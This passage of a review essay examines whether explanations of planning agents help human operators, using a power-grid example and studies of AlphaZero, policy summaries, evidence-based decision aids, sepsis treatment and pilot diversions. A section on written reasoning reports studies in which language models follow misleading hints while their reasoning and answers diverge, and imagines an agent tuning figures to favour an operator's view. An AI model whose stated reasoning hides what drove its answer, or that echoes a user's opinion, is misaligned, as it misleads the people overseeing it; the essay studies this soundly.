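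- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

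Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
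|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but almost half of the total gain came from one of them. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If scores changed by whole puzzles, those counts and that average would give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but far less clearly.

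The study had no control group, so it can't show why the players improved. They might have learned the concepts, or just come to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. A second group could have studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, the comparison the researchers used for the earlier version of the program. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that examples selected by concept helped people more than any other set of AlphaZero's moves would have.

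It is also unclear whether the new concepts cause AlphaZero's choices. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports that the network solved more puzzles on a theme when the matching concept was strengthened inside it. But the concepts tested this way were familiar chess themes that people had labelled, not the newly discovered ones.

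The grandmasters' comments show that an operator would get little of this in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king enough to justify sacrificing the queen later. The grandmaster could follow this plan after seeing the sequence of moves. The researchers wrote the descriptions of the concepts themselves and warn that these may be incomplete.

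### When the agent writes out its reasoning

Many language-model agents write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so they seem to avoid the problem of hidden planning. Apart from the activations, this text is the only record of their reasoning. When a language model is instead used to describe a separate search tree, a program can check the description against the tree.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 12 open-weight models' answers to 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a suggestion that the user preferred a certain answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to, its reasoning and its visible answer diverged. Judging by the title, the reasoning could include information that the answer left out. The rate of divergence ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

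Some of those models might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, so the hint may not have caused every case. The rate also compares two texts with each other, not with the computation that produced them, so a model that mentioned the hint in neither text could look consistent even if the hint had decided its answer.

Suppose a power grid operator writes, "I'd cut the generator, but what do you think?" The agent agrees and gives three paragraphs about thermal limits. If the agent agreed because of her remark, those paragraphs don't independently support her view, even though they are sound.

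Other results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length, but the study tested only hints about the user's opinion. Another study it describes found that written reasoning is also frequently unfaithful in natural settings, where nobody has planted a hint. The paper adds that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

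The best defence of written reasoning is that a model sometimes depends on it to reach an answer. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so it's not surprising that the text leaves the hint out. If a task requires more steps than the network can carry out internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text should reveal much more about how it reached the answer. Comparing three actions across several hours of changing demand is probably closer to this second kind of task.

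The argument is plausible, but it covers only the steps the model needs to write down. An agent might write out 2 + 0.05 × 300 = 17 and use the result, yet have chosen the 5% because it made the operator's preferred option look good. The argument also gets weaker as models improve, because a more capable network can do more steps without writing them down.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. For the power line, a tester could change the cost of a second overload from 300 to 3,000 halfway through the reasoning. Switching would then cost 152 on average, so an agent that was using the calculation should stop recommending it. If the agent still recommends switching without correcting the error, the calculation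 probably didn't affect its recommendation.

### What an operator can use now

An operator can't build a probe during a shift. Bush's team needed access to the agent's activations, a list of concepts to look for and 3,000 games of training data. The agent's developer could build the probe in advance and give her a display of, say, the next three switches the agent plans to make. Before relying on the display, she should ask the developer how often the agent carries out the displayed plan, and how often editing the plan changes the agent's actions. If the developer can answer only the first question, the display is a useful forecast of the agent's behaviour but doesn't explain it.

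The operator can also change the agent's inputs, which requires no access to the neural network. For example, marking the northern line as out of service can test the agent as well as correct its data. If the agent still recommends sending power through that line, something is wrong. If the recommendation changes, she learns that it depends on the line's status, but not what the agent expects to happen there. The new input has to be physically possible, or the agent may respond to a situation it has never encountered.

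With a language-model agent, the easiest precaution is for the operator to ask for its recommendation before giving her own opinion. If she has already given one, she can start a new session without it and compare the answers, preferably several times because the same model can answer differently each time. She should also have access to the full reasoning where the system provides it, since the short answer may leave out something important. Ordinary software can redo the arithmetic, and a power-flow simulator can show whether the proposed switch would overload another line, though neither check reveals why the agent chose it.

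## Do explanations help people predict, correct or learn from the agent?

In experiments, explanations often help people predict what an agent will do, and good ones can teach beginners about the task. There is much less evidence that explanations help people catch an agent's mistakes or make better decisions. The results are hard to compare because "helping" can mean at least five things.

| Outcome | How researchers usually measure it | For the overloaded line |
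|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity or usefulness | The operator finds the comparison of 17 with 40 clear |
| Trusting the agent | A questionnaire | She says she would rely on its advice |
| Predicting the agent | Guesses about its next action | She knows it would cut the generator if the risk were above 12.7% |
| Noticing its errors | How often people reject wrong advice | She realises that the 5% should be 20% |
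| Deciding better | The score or cost of the final decisions | Her decisions cost less on average |

Researchers often report several of these together. For example, *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual interface that answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions about an agent, and concludes that it "promotes trust and understanding" better than text. Unlike understanding, which is nearly always good, more trust is good only if the agent deserves it. The interface takes its answers from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, so it could increase trust in the agent even if the tree imitates it badly.

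### People liked the text but predicted better with the tree

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested whether people do best with the explanations they prefer. They recruited 231 online workers to predict the behaviour of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a decision tree with three levels of yes-or-no checks. Each participant saw these rules as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with better formatting, or program code. All four versions described the car's policy exactly, so any difference in results came from the format.

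Participants watched the car for a minute, then saw four short clips and chose from five options what the car would do next. They then repeated the task with an explanation. People given the tree answered about one more of the four questions correctly than people given either kind of text. However, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the code, so a designer who relied on ratings would have chosen a format that helped people predict the car less well than the tree did. Trust didn't differ significantly between the formats.

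The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with little computer science experience. Grid operators read technical diagrams every day but often can't program, so it isn't obvious which group they resemble.

In the first video, some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, though it followed the same policy both times. Those who saw it succeed had a better attitude towards the agent, but they didn't predict its behaviour any better. An operator's attitude could be swayed in the same way if the first switch she approves is the one in twenty that ends in a second overload.

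These results are about how to present rules that a person can read in full. A person wrote the car's policy, and it fitted on one screen. A learned planning agent's policy for a power grid would be too large for that, and a small decision tree that imitated it would have to leave out parts of the policy.

Explanations that people rate higher sometimes also help them predict better. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about what a simulated search-and-rescue team would do. They got more right with the paper's new explanations than with an older kind, and rated the new ones higher even though the new ones were more complex. According to the paper, the new explanations probably improved predictions because they showed both what was certain to happen and what was uncertain.

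### Showing people a few important moments

People can also learn to predict an agent by watching it act. Random clips are an inefficient way to do this, because in most situations it hardly matters what the agent does. A policy summary instead shows a small selection of revealing moments. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested an algorithm that selects moments by how much the agent's choice matters according to its own values:

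importance of state s = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

For the overloaded line, this is −17 − (−40) = 23. On a quiet night when the two best actions have values of −2 and −2.1, it is only 0.1, so the summary would leave that night out. The algorithm also skips moments that closely resemble ones it has already chosen. An earlier version subtracted the lowest value instead of the second-highest. Huber's team changed this because their agents had hardly tried some actions, so the lowest value might be meaningless.

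Three agents learned to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One was rewarded for points, one only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. In an online study, 133 people watched five clips of each agent, chosen either by an algorithm or at random, with or without heat maps. For each pair of agents, they picked the one they would want to play for them. The table shows how often they picked the agent that scored more points. Guessing would give 50%.

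| | Random clips | Selected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Without heat maps | 54% | 70% |
| With heat maps | 65% | 71% |

Showing selected clips instead of random ones made a significant difference when there were no heat maps. Adding heat maps to random clips may have helped a little, but adding them to selected clips made almost no difference. When people described the agents' strategies in writing, those who saw both selected clips and heat maps did best, though their lead over people who saw only selected clips could be due to chance. Many people didn't know how to interpret the maps. One participant wasn't sure whether an agent that looked around more was better than one that concentrated on a small area.

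For an operator, the main weakness of this method is that it relies on the agent's own values. If the agent wrongly assigns similar values to switching and waiting, that situation gets a score near zero and the summary leaves it out. The agent's developer could fix this fairly easily by adding clips in which the agent's predictions were badly wrong.

### Do people make better decisions?

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in a game where people drove a taxi around a grid based on New York. The agent forecast where passengers would request rides and then recommended a move. The explanation was a map coloured by demand relative to the number of taxis, with arrows showing the agent's recommended move in each square. People could also see which information had most affected the forecast. The researchers compared this with five separate heat maps made by LIME,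 a standard method that changes an agent's inputs slightly to see which ones affect its output.

Each of the 28 participants played 12 moves with each kind of explanation. They rated the new explanations higher on every question and chose their moves about 27% faster with them. They also averaged more points (98.18 compared with 90.18), but this difference could be chance (p = 0.08). The paper's abstract says that participants achieved a higher reward but doesn't mention that the difference wasn't significant.

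Nobody played without an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations helped at all. Schleibaum and colleagues also recorded how often people followed the advice, but they don't report it in their results section. If the higher earnings were real, people may have followed a good agent more often without getting any better at judging its advice.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study at Georgia Tech, in which 286 people answered commonsense questions about imaginary characters while a virtual robot suggested answers. Seven groups received different kinds of explanation, all written by the researchers, and an eighth received none. The robot was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and its explanations for those questions supported the wrong answer.

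People rated how well they understood the robot on a scale with a maximum of 210. The score was 177 for people given counterfactual explanations, which described how the story would have to change for the next most likely answer to be right. It was 158 for people given no explanation and 145 for people shown the probability of each answer. But the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, in trust, or in how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. People who rated the robot as more explainable also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.56), but were only slightly more accurate (0.15).

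With about 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also told participants that a different robot was advising them on each question, so nobody could learn when to trust a particular robot, whereas an operator might work with the same agent for years. A quiz about people's preferences is also very different from planning on a power grid.

Even so, the result is discouraging, especially since Silva's Georgia Tech team cites an earlier experiment in which people agreed with a decision tool more often when it gave an explanation, even if it was wrong. The main evidence in the other direction is Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan's experiment, in which comparisons with other routes helped people notice when a robot had the wrong priorities. The results may differ because those participants could check the comparisons against a price list, whereas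 the explanations in the quiz mostly gave reasons for the robot's answer.

### The effect of how often the agent is wrong

An explanation that makes people accept more advice can help or harm them, depending on how much of the advice is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes an operator accept 90% of correct recommendations instead of 80%, but also 60% of wrong ones instead of 40%. Rejecting a sound recommendation to switch costs her an extra 23 on average, and accepting a recommendation to switch when the real risk is 20% costs her an extra 22.

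| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Extra cost per 100 decisions, no explanation | Extra cost per 100 decisions, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 481 | 285 |
| 36% | 611 | 622 |
| 50% | 670 | 775 |

The same explanation looks excellent in the first row, pointless in the second and harmful in the third. The middle row has about the same share of wrong advice as the Georgia Tech quiz. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how an explanation would perform with a more reliable agent. It is much more useful to report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice, as in the Georgia Tech study. An engineer could then estimate the effect for any error rate, although people may become less careful when errors are rare.

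### Watching a path planner search

In An and colleagues' experiment with passenger vehicles, people disliked drawings of the search tree. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) tested whether such drawings can teach people how a planner works. The study used two algorithms that find a route around obstacles, Theta\*, which searches a grid systematically, and Informed RRT\*, which tries random points. Both build a search tree, though neither is a learned agent.

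Forty university staff and students took part, 20 for each algorithm. None knew these algorithms in any depth. They could add or remove obstacles and watch the route change. The display had five levels, each showing more than the one before. Level four added the search tree, and level five added an animation of the whole search. At every level, participants answered the same eight questions about how the algorithm worked and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

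| | Correct at level 1 | Correct at level 5 | Confidence at level 1 | Confidence at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta\* | 32% | 54% | 58.5 | 75.2 |
| Informed RRT\* | 47% | 63% | 57.3 | 72.8 |

People understood more by the end, when they had seen the whole search, but they still got many answers wrong. Their confidence rose whether or not their answers were right, and Zou and Borst warn that more transparency can make people overconfident. The participants were already overconfident at the start, though, and on average the gap between their confidence and accuracy didn't grow. It fell from about 26 points to 21 for Theta\* and stayed at about 10 for Informed RRT\*. This comparison is rough because people also gave a confidence rating when they said they couldn't answer.

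Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Everyone saw the levels in the same order and had up to an hour with the same questions. A group that saw the first level five times would have shown how much people learn without any extra information.

Parts of the display were misleading. Theta\* examines points, but the display drew them as squares, which led some participants to change correct answers to wrong ones. Theta\* always moved to the point with the lowest estimated cost, but the display didn't make this clear, and others thought it searched at random because the highlighted square kept jumping around the map. Similarly, when AlphaZero's exploration bonus makes its search turn briefly to waiting, an operator watching the search might mistakenly conclude that the agent is having doubts.

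An operator also needs to judge whether a particular route is good, but none of the eight questions tested that. Someone could understand Theta\* perfectly and still not notice that its map was out of date.

### Operators of unmanned vehicles and ships

Human-factors researchers studied these questions under the name "agent transparency" before most work on explaining learned agents. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants played operators directing several kinds of unmanned vehicles to complete missions. The researchers varied how much the agent revealed and measured performance, trust and workload.

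Much of this research uses a model with three layers of information: what the agent plans to do, why, and what it predicts will happen. On the grid, these would be the recommendation to switch, the comparison of 17 with 40, and the forecast for the evening peak. Designers can also show how uncertain the forecast is.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises two experiments based on this model. More transparency could improve operators' performance and help them trust the agent to the right degree, without necessarily increasing their workload. Trust rose as the agent revealed more, but adding uncertainty to the display didn't increase it further. That is reasonable, since an operator who learns that a forecast is uncertain ought to become more careful.

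Later reviews associate more transparency with more accurate use of automation, and don't find that it slows decisions or increases the workload people report. Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, treats performance, response time, awareness of the situation, usability and workload as separate variables, which is better than combining them into one "helpfulness" score.

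Some of this research involves professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that includes van de Merwe's work. These navigators are much closer to grid operators than online volunteers are. But their task was to interpret information, which is easier than overruling a bad manoeuvre with another ship approaching.

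### What beginners learned from one curling shot

An operator might also learn something from an explanation that she can use without the agent. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves improved, but that study had no control group. *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions* (Silva, Bowling and Lelis, 2021) used two comparison groups in teaching curling strategy to beginners.

In curling, players slide stones towards a target and score for those closest to its centre. A tree-search program chose a shot that would stop near the centre, behind another of the player's stones, where the opponent would struggle to remove it. It estimated a 63% chance of winning the game. A second program then explained the shot as follows:

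1. It simulated 10,000 slightly different versions of the shot, using a model of how accurately Olympic players throw.
2. It estimated the player's chance of winning with each version.
3. It looked for the feature that best separated good versions from bad ones, such as whether the stone touched a certain line.
4. It showed a shot that differed from the recommended one in that feature but was otherwise as similar as possible, along with the change in the chance of winning.
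5. It kept the versions that shared this feature with the recommended shot, and looked for the next most useful feature among them.

One explanation, for example, showed that a shot that didn't touch a line through the centre would reduce the chance of winning by 12%.

The 122 participants, nearly all of them new to curling, read about a single shot. One group saw only the shot and its 63% chance of winning. A second group also saw the real explanation. A third group instead saw an explanation with the same number of features, chosen to be as uninformative as possible. Everyone then answered questions about four new positions without help.

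| Group | Average correct, out of 4 | Written reasons that mentioned protecting stones |
|---|---|---|
| Shot only | 1.68 | 38% |
| Uninformative explanation | 1.61 | 25% |
| Real explanation | 2.83 | 73% |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The real explanation made a large difference, and the uninformative one didn't help. This is a much better test than asking for ratings. The written reasons are weaker evidence because they were optional, but they suggest people had learned the idea behind the shot.

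The participants may have learned only that one idea. All four test positions involved hiding one stone behind another, and participants answered the questions straight after the lesson. Beginners also have more to learn than an experienced grid operator. But the method could suit operator training. The program could delay the recommended switch by twenty minutes or move it to a neighbouring substation, and show how each change affects the expected cost. An operator could then practise on new cases with the agent turned off.

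### Why realistic tests are difficult

Recent work still doesn't show whether the results of these experiments carry over to a control room. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) studies a more realistic task and combines the agent's trajectory, a breakdown of its reward, and saliency maps. However, it bases its conclusions on the agent's behaviour, whereas evidence that controllers made better decisions would be far more convincing.

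*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measured how people performed while working with an agent and found no significant difference between groups with and without explanations (p = 0.151). The paper suggests that explanations helped people adapt faster, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.313). It also raises the possibility that explanations can disrupt experienced users, who may quickly form their own understanding of the agent. If so, studies of beginners could overstate how much explanations help professional operators.

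Rare errors are another obstacle. If an agent gives wrong advice 2% of the time, a session with 14 decisions has a 75% chance of containing no wrong advice (0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75). Researchers would need about 250 decisions to see five errors. Adding wrong advice deliberately takes much less time, but participants who encounter an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than an operator who hasn't seen one for weeks.

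A grid company could get around this by including occasional wrong recommendations in its operators' simulator training over several months. Some operators would see the recommendations with explanations, and others would see them without. The company could then compare how often each group rejected the wrong recommendations and accepted the right ones.

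## How does advice from a planning agent compare with decision support built on data?

Data-centric decision support tools show people measurements, forecasts, past cases or evidence and leave the plan to them. A planning agent predicts what each action would lead to and usually recommends one. In some experiments, people who see evidence without a recommendation are less likely to repeat the system's mistakes. But they don't reliably make better decisions, and past data helps little when an operator is considering an action nobody has tried.

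Some researchers use the term "data-centric explanations" differently, to mean explanations of a model's training data, including where it came from and what it leaves out.

### What each approach can tell the operator

For the overloaded line, a data-centric display might show the load on every line, the evening's demand forecast and the most similar past evenings. The operator could see that trouble is likely, but she would still have to think of switching the substation and work out where the power would then go.

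| | Planning agent | Data-centric support |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What follows if we do this? | What is happening, and what is likely? |
| What she can check | The agent's inputs, and its predictions once she has acted | Measurements and past cases, before she acts |
| New situations | Can simulate an untried action, perhaps wrongly | Has no relevant cases, or shows cases that only look similar |
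| Typical failure | A confident prediction from a flawed model | A pattern mistaken for a cause, or a good option nobody thought of |
| Effort | Little to accept the advice, much more to check it | She has to make the plan herself |

Professionals seem to care a lot about being able to check a system's output. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following a team that built a system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. The clinicians wanted to compare its predictions with their own assessment, although the developers had expected them to ask how the model worked. A simple graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video let the clinicians make this comparison, because they could replay the parts with a high score.

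The system predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy for one infant whom the clinicians had judged to be at low risk. They watched the video again, carried out a further assessment and still saw no clear signs of the condition, but decided to monitor the child more closely. The study covered only nine infants and doesn't establish whether the system improved any diagnosis. A grid forecast could similarly identify the line and hour behind a warning so that the operator could check the meters, but she can't check a proposed switch this way because it hasn't happened yet.

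### A weather sign before an emergency

Suppose the wind dropped suddenly before 60% of past emergencies, but in only 20% of comparable hours that ended without one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure how strongly an observation x supports a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Here the weight is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1, so observing that the wind has dropped triples the odds of an emergency. A 30% risk has odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Tripling them gives 1.29, which is a risk of 56%, so the expected cost of waiting rises from 60 to about 113. If the wind hasn't dropped, the weight is ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 and the risk falls to 18%. The expected cost of waiting is then about 35, less than that of cutting the generator.

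But neither result gives any information about switching. Waiting was already the worst of the three options, so a drop in the wind doesn't help the operator choose between the other two. If nobody has switched this substation in such conditions, the operator can't estimate the risk of a second overload from the records. An agent can at least simulate the switch, although learned world models tend to be least accurate for unfamiliar actions.

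Adding up the weights of several signs can also mislead her, because it works only if each sign provides independent evidence. If two weather stations report the same drop in the wind and the program counts both, the calculated risk becomes 79%, though the second report adds no new information. Le and colleagues suggest letting an expert scale down the weight of a feature she considers unimportant, so the operator could set the second station's weight to zero.

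A harder problem is that the records include the effects of operators' own actions. If operators usually cut a generator as soon as the wind dropped, few emergencies would have followed, and a drop in wind would look harmless in the data. An operator who relied on that record and waited could face an emergency.

### The case against recommending anything

A tool may or may not recommend an action, whether it uses past data or simulation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to recommendations from any source. He argues that people tend to either follow them blindly or ignore them, and that explanations have done little to change this because people often don't engage with the explanations. A recommendation also draws attention to a single option. He thinks a contrastive explanation makes this worse because it argues for the recommended option and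 against all the others.

Miller proposes that the program help people test their own ideas, an approach he calls Evaluative AI. The program can narrow down the options, but the person chooses which to examine and sees evidence for and against each. His mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible conditions. A doctor who selects one might see that the lesion's colour and location support the diagnosis but its asymmetric shape counts against it.

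A planning agent could also work this way, setting out the case for and against cutting the generator without making a recommendation. Miller expects such tools to need planning and optimisation methods.

One study he cites suggests why evidence against an option matters. Trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. Those who made the best decisions formed an idea quickly and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

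Miller recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, made by an accountable person who has time to explore. That probably includes an operator with an hour before the overload, but not one with two minutes. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort.

But his criticism of contrastive explanations is too broad. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan tested route comparisons that also gave the advantages of the rejected routes, and these comparisons helped people notice when a robot's priorities were wrong.

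### House prices and incomes

Le's team tested Miller's idea on 302 people recruited online, who judged from six features whether a house had a low, medium or high price. Each person saw 12 houses, chosen so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence, and the rest saw evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction.

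| | Prediction with its evidence | Same evidence, no prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (error in the stated probabilities) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Showing evidence on all three prices led to the most accurate judgements and took no longer. Compared with showing the prediction, it greatly reduced over-reliance but slightly increased under-reliance.

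But over-reliance causes unusually many mistakes when the model is wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a model that was wrong 5% of the time, they would make about 21 mistakes per 100 decisions with the prediction and 26 with the evidence. The evidence would lead to fewer mistakes only if the model was wrong at least 24% of the time. These figures count everyone who rejected a wrong prediction as having found the right answer, which favours the evidence. They are only a rough guide, because people would probably adjust to a better model.

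The evidence can also mislead. In a follow-up experiment, 95 other people explained their answers in writing. For one house, the correct answer was a high price, but all the evidence pointed to a medium one, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

A later experiment was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, participants clicked one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against.

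| Help given | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.154), but people who received evidence took significantly longer. Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. Of those with the buttons, 63% opened both sides for every person they judged. But most opened the two within seconds of each other, and the evidence doesn't seem to have changed how they reasoned.

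Several differences between the experiments might explain the results. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence by default, used fewer features and gave people more practice. They also offered three possible answers. When there are only two, evidence against one is also evidence for the other, so showing both sides adds little to an ordinary explanation.

The most important difference may be how often the model was wrong. Kornowicz's model misjudged 5 of the 20 people in the experiment, or 25%. Based on the error rates in the house-price study, evidence and recommendations would be expected to work equally well at almost exactly that rate. Le's study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the evidence was better than no help.

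### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Two decision-support designs can produce equally accurate decisions but different kinds of error. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same whether people saw recommendations, evidence or no AI support. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation needed roughly as much as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

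This shift toward a lower standard of evidence, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't always harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Suppose an operator must either cut the generator, which costs 40, or risk an emergency that costs 200. She should cut it whenever the risk is above 20%, because waiting for stronger evidence would lose money on average.

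The paper also says that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices. That goes beyond the experiment, which compared members of the public with different levels of knowledge about the task.

### Trauma teams and pilots

Results from professionals are mixed. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical providers limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. One display summarised the patient's information as it came in. Another also gave a recommendation at the end, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

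The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times higher with information and a recommendation than with no AI. With information alone, they were 1.26 times higher, but that increase could be due to chance. The difference between showing information alone and adding a recommendation could also be due to chance. The recommendation may explain only part of the improvement. In about a third of the decisions with a correct recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared. In only 15 of 306 did the participant change a wrong answer to the right one after seeing it.

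Recommendations did worse than data alone in a flight simulator experiment. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes how 32 professional pilots had to choose an airport for an emergency diversion. In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover best because it didn't account for heavy traffic there. Pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those who had only a table of airport data. Continuous hints about problems at nearby airports worked better than recommendations, but the fewest pilots chose Hanover when they had only the table.

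The recommendations didn't save time compared with the hints either, because pilots had to stop and check them. Only about eight pilots used each version, and the researchers built the Hanover scenario around information the AI didn't have. But the scenario closely resembles one where a grid operator knows that a crew is working on the northern line and the agent doesn't have that information. The pilots said choosing an airport was easier than collecting the information from several sources. If grid operators have the same difficulty, a well-designed table might help them more than a better planner.

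### Learning treatments from hospital records

Some systems learn a plan from past data without trying any actions. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), the system sorts patients into 750 states and considers 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. For each state, it calculates which combination should lead to the fewest deaths, taking later treatments into account.

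This is close to what a planning agent does, but the program learns only from records of choices that doctors made. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to dying patients, the records will link the drug with death unless the 750 states capture how ill those patients were. The program also can't try an unusual treatment to check whether its estimate of that treatment is wrong.

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they used the AI Clinician on real cases. Some ignored it throughout, some followed at least part of every recommendation, and others accepted or rejected each one as a whole. The rest negotiated, for instance by following one part of the advice and delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI but didn't seem to change how often they agreed with it. The study can't show whether negotiating led to better care,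 because nobody knows the best treatment for such patients.

A follow-up, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, used expert ratings to get around this problem. It tested a different model, which finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. With 12 possible treatments, each rate is based on about eight cases on average, which is as little evidence as the eight simulations of waiting in the search-tree example.

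The researchers first compared the model's advice with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. The advice scored better overall, but it lost this advantage in some kinds of complex case that doctors are most likely to want help with, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely.

They then gave complex cases to 228 critical-care physicians. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

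| Advice shown | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice was significantly better than no advice. A single recommendation was significantly better than a list of treatments to avoid, which is some evidence against the view that less prescriptive advice protects people's judgement. The comparison doesn't directly test Miller's proposal, though, because the lists didn't set out the evidence for and against each treatment.

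The physicians did much better with the single recommendation than they would have by following it. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different drug plan. These choices were far more likely to be top-rated than choices further away. Poor recommendations also influenced them. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

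A study that records only whether an operator accepts or rejects advice would miss cases where she adjusts it, such as by switching a neighbouring substation instead of the one the agent recommended.

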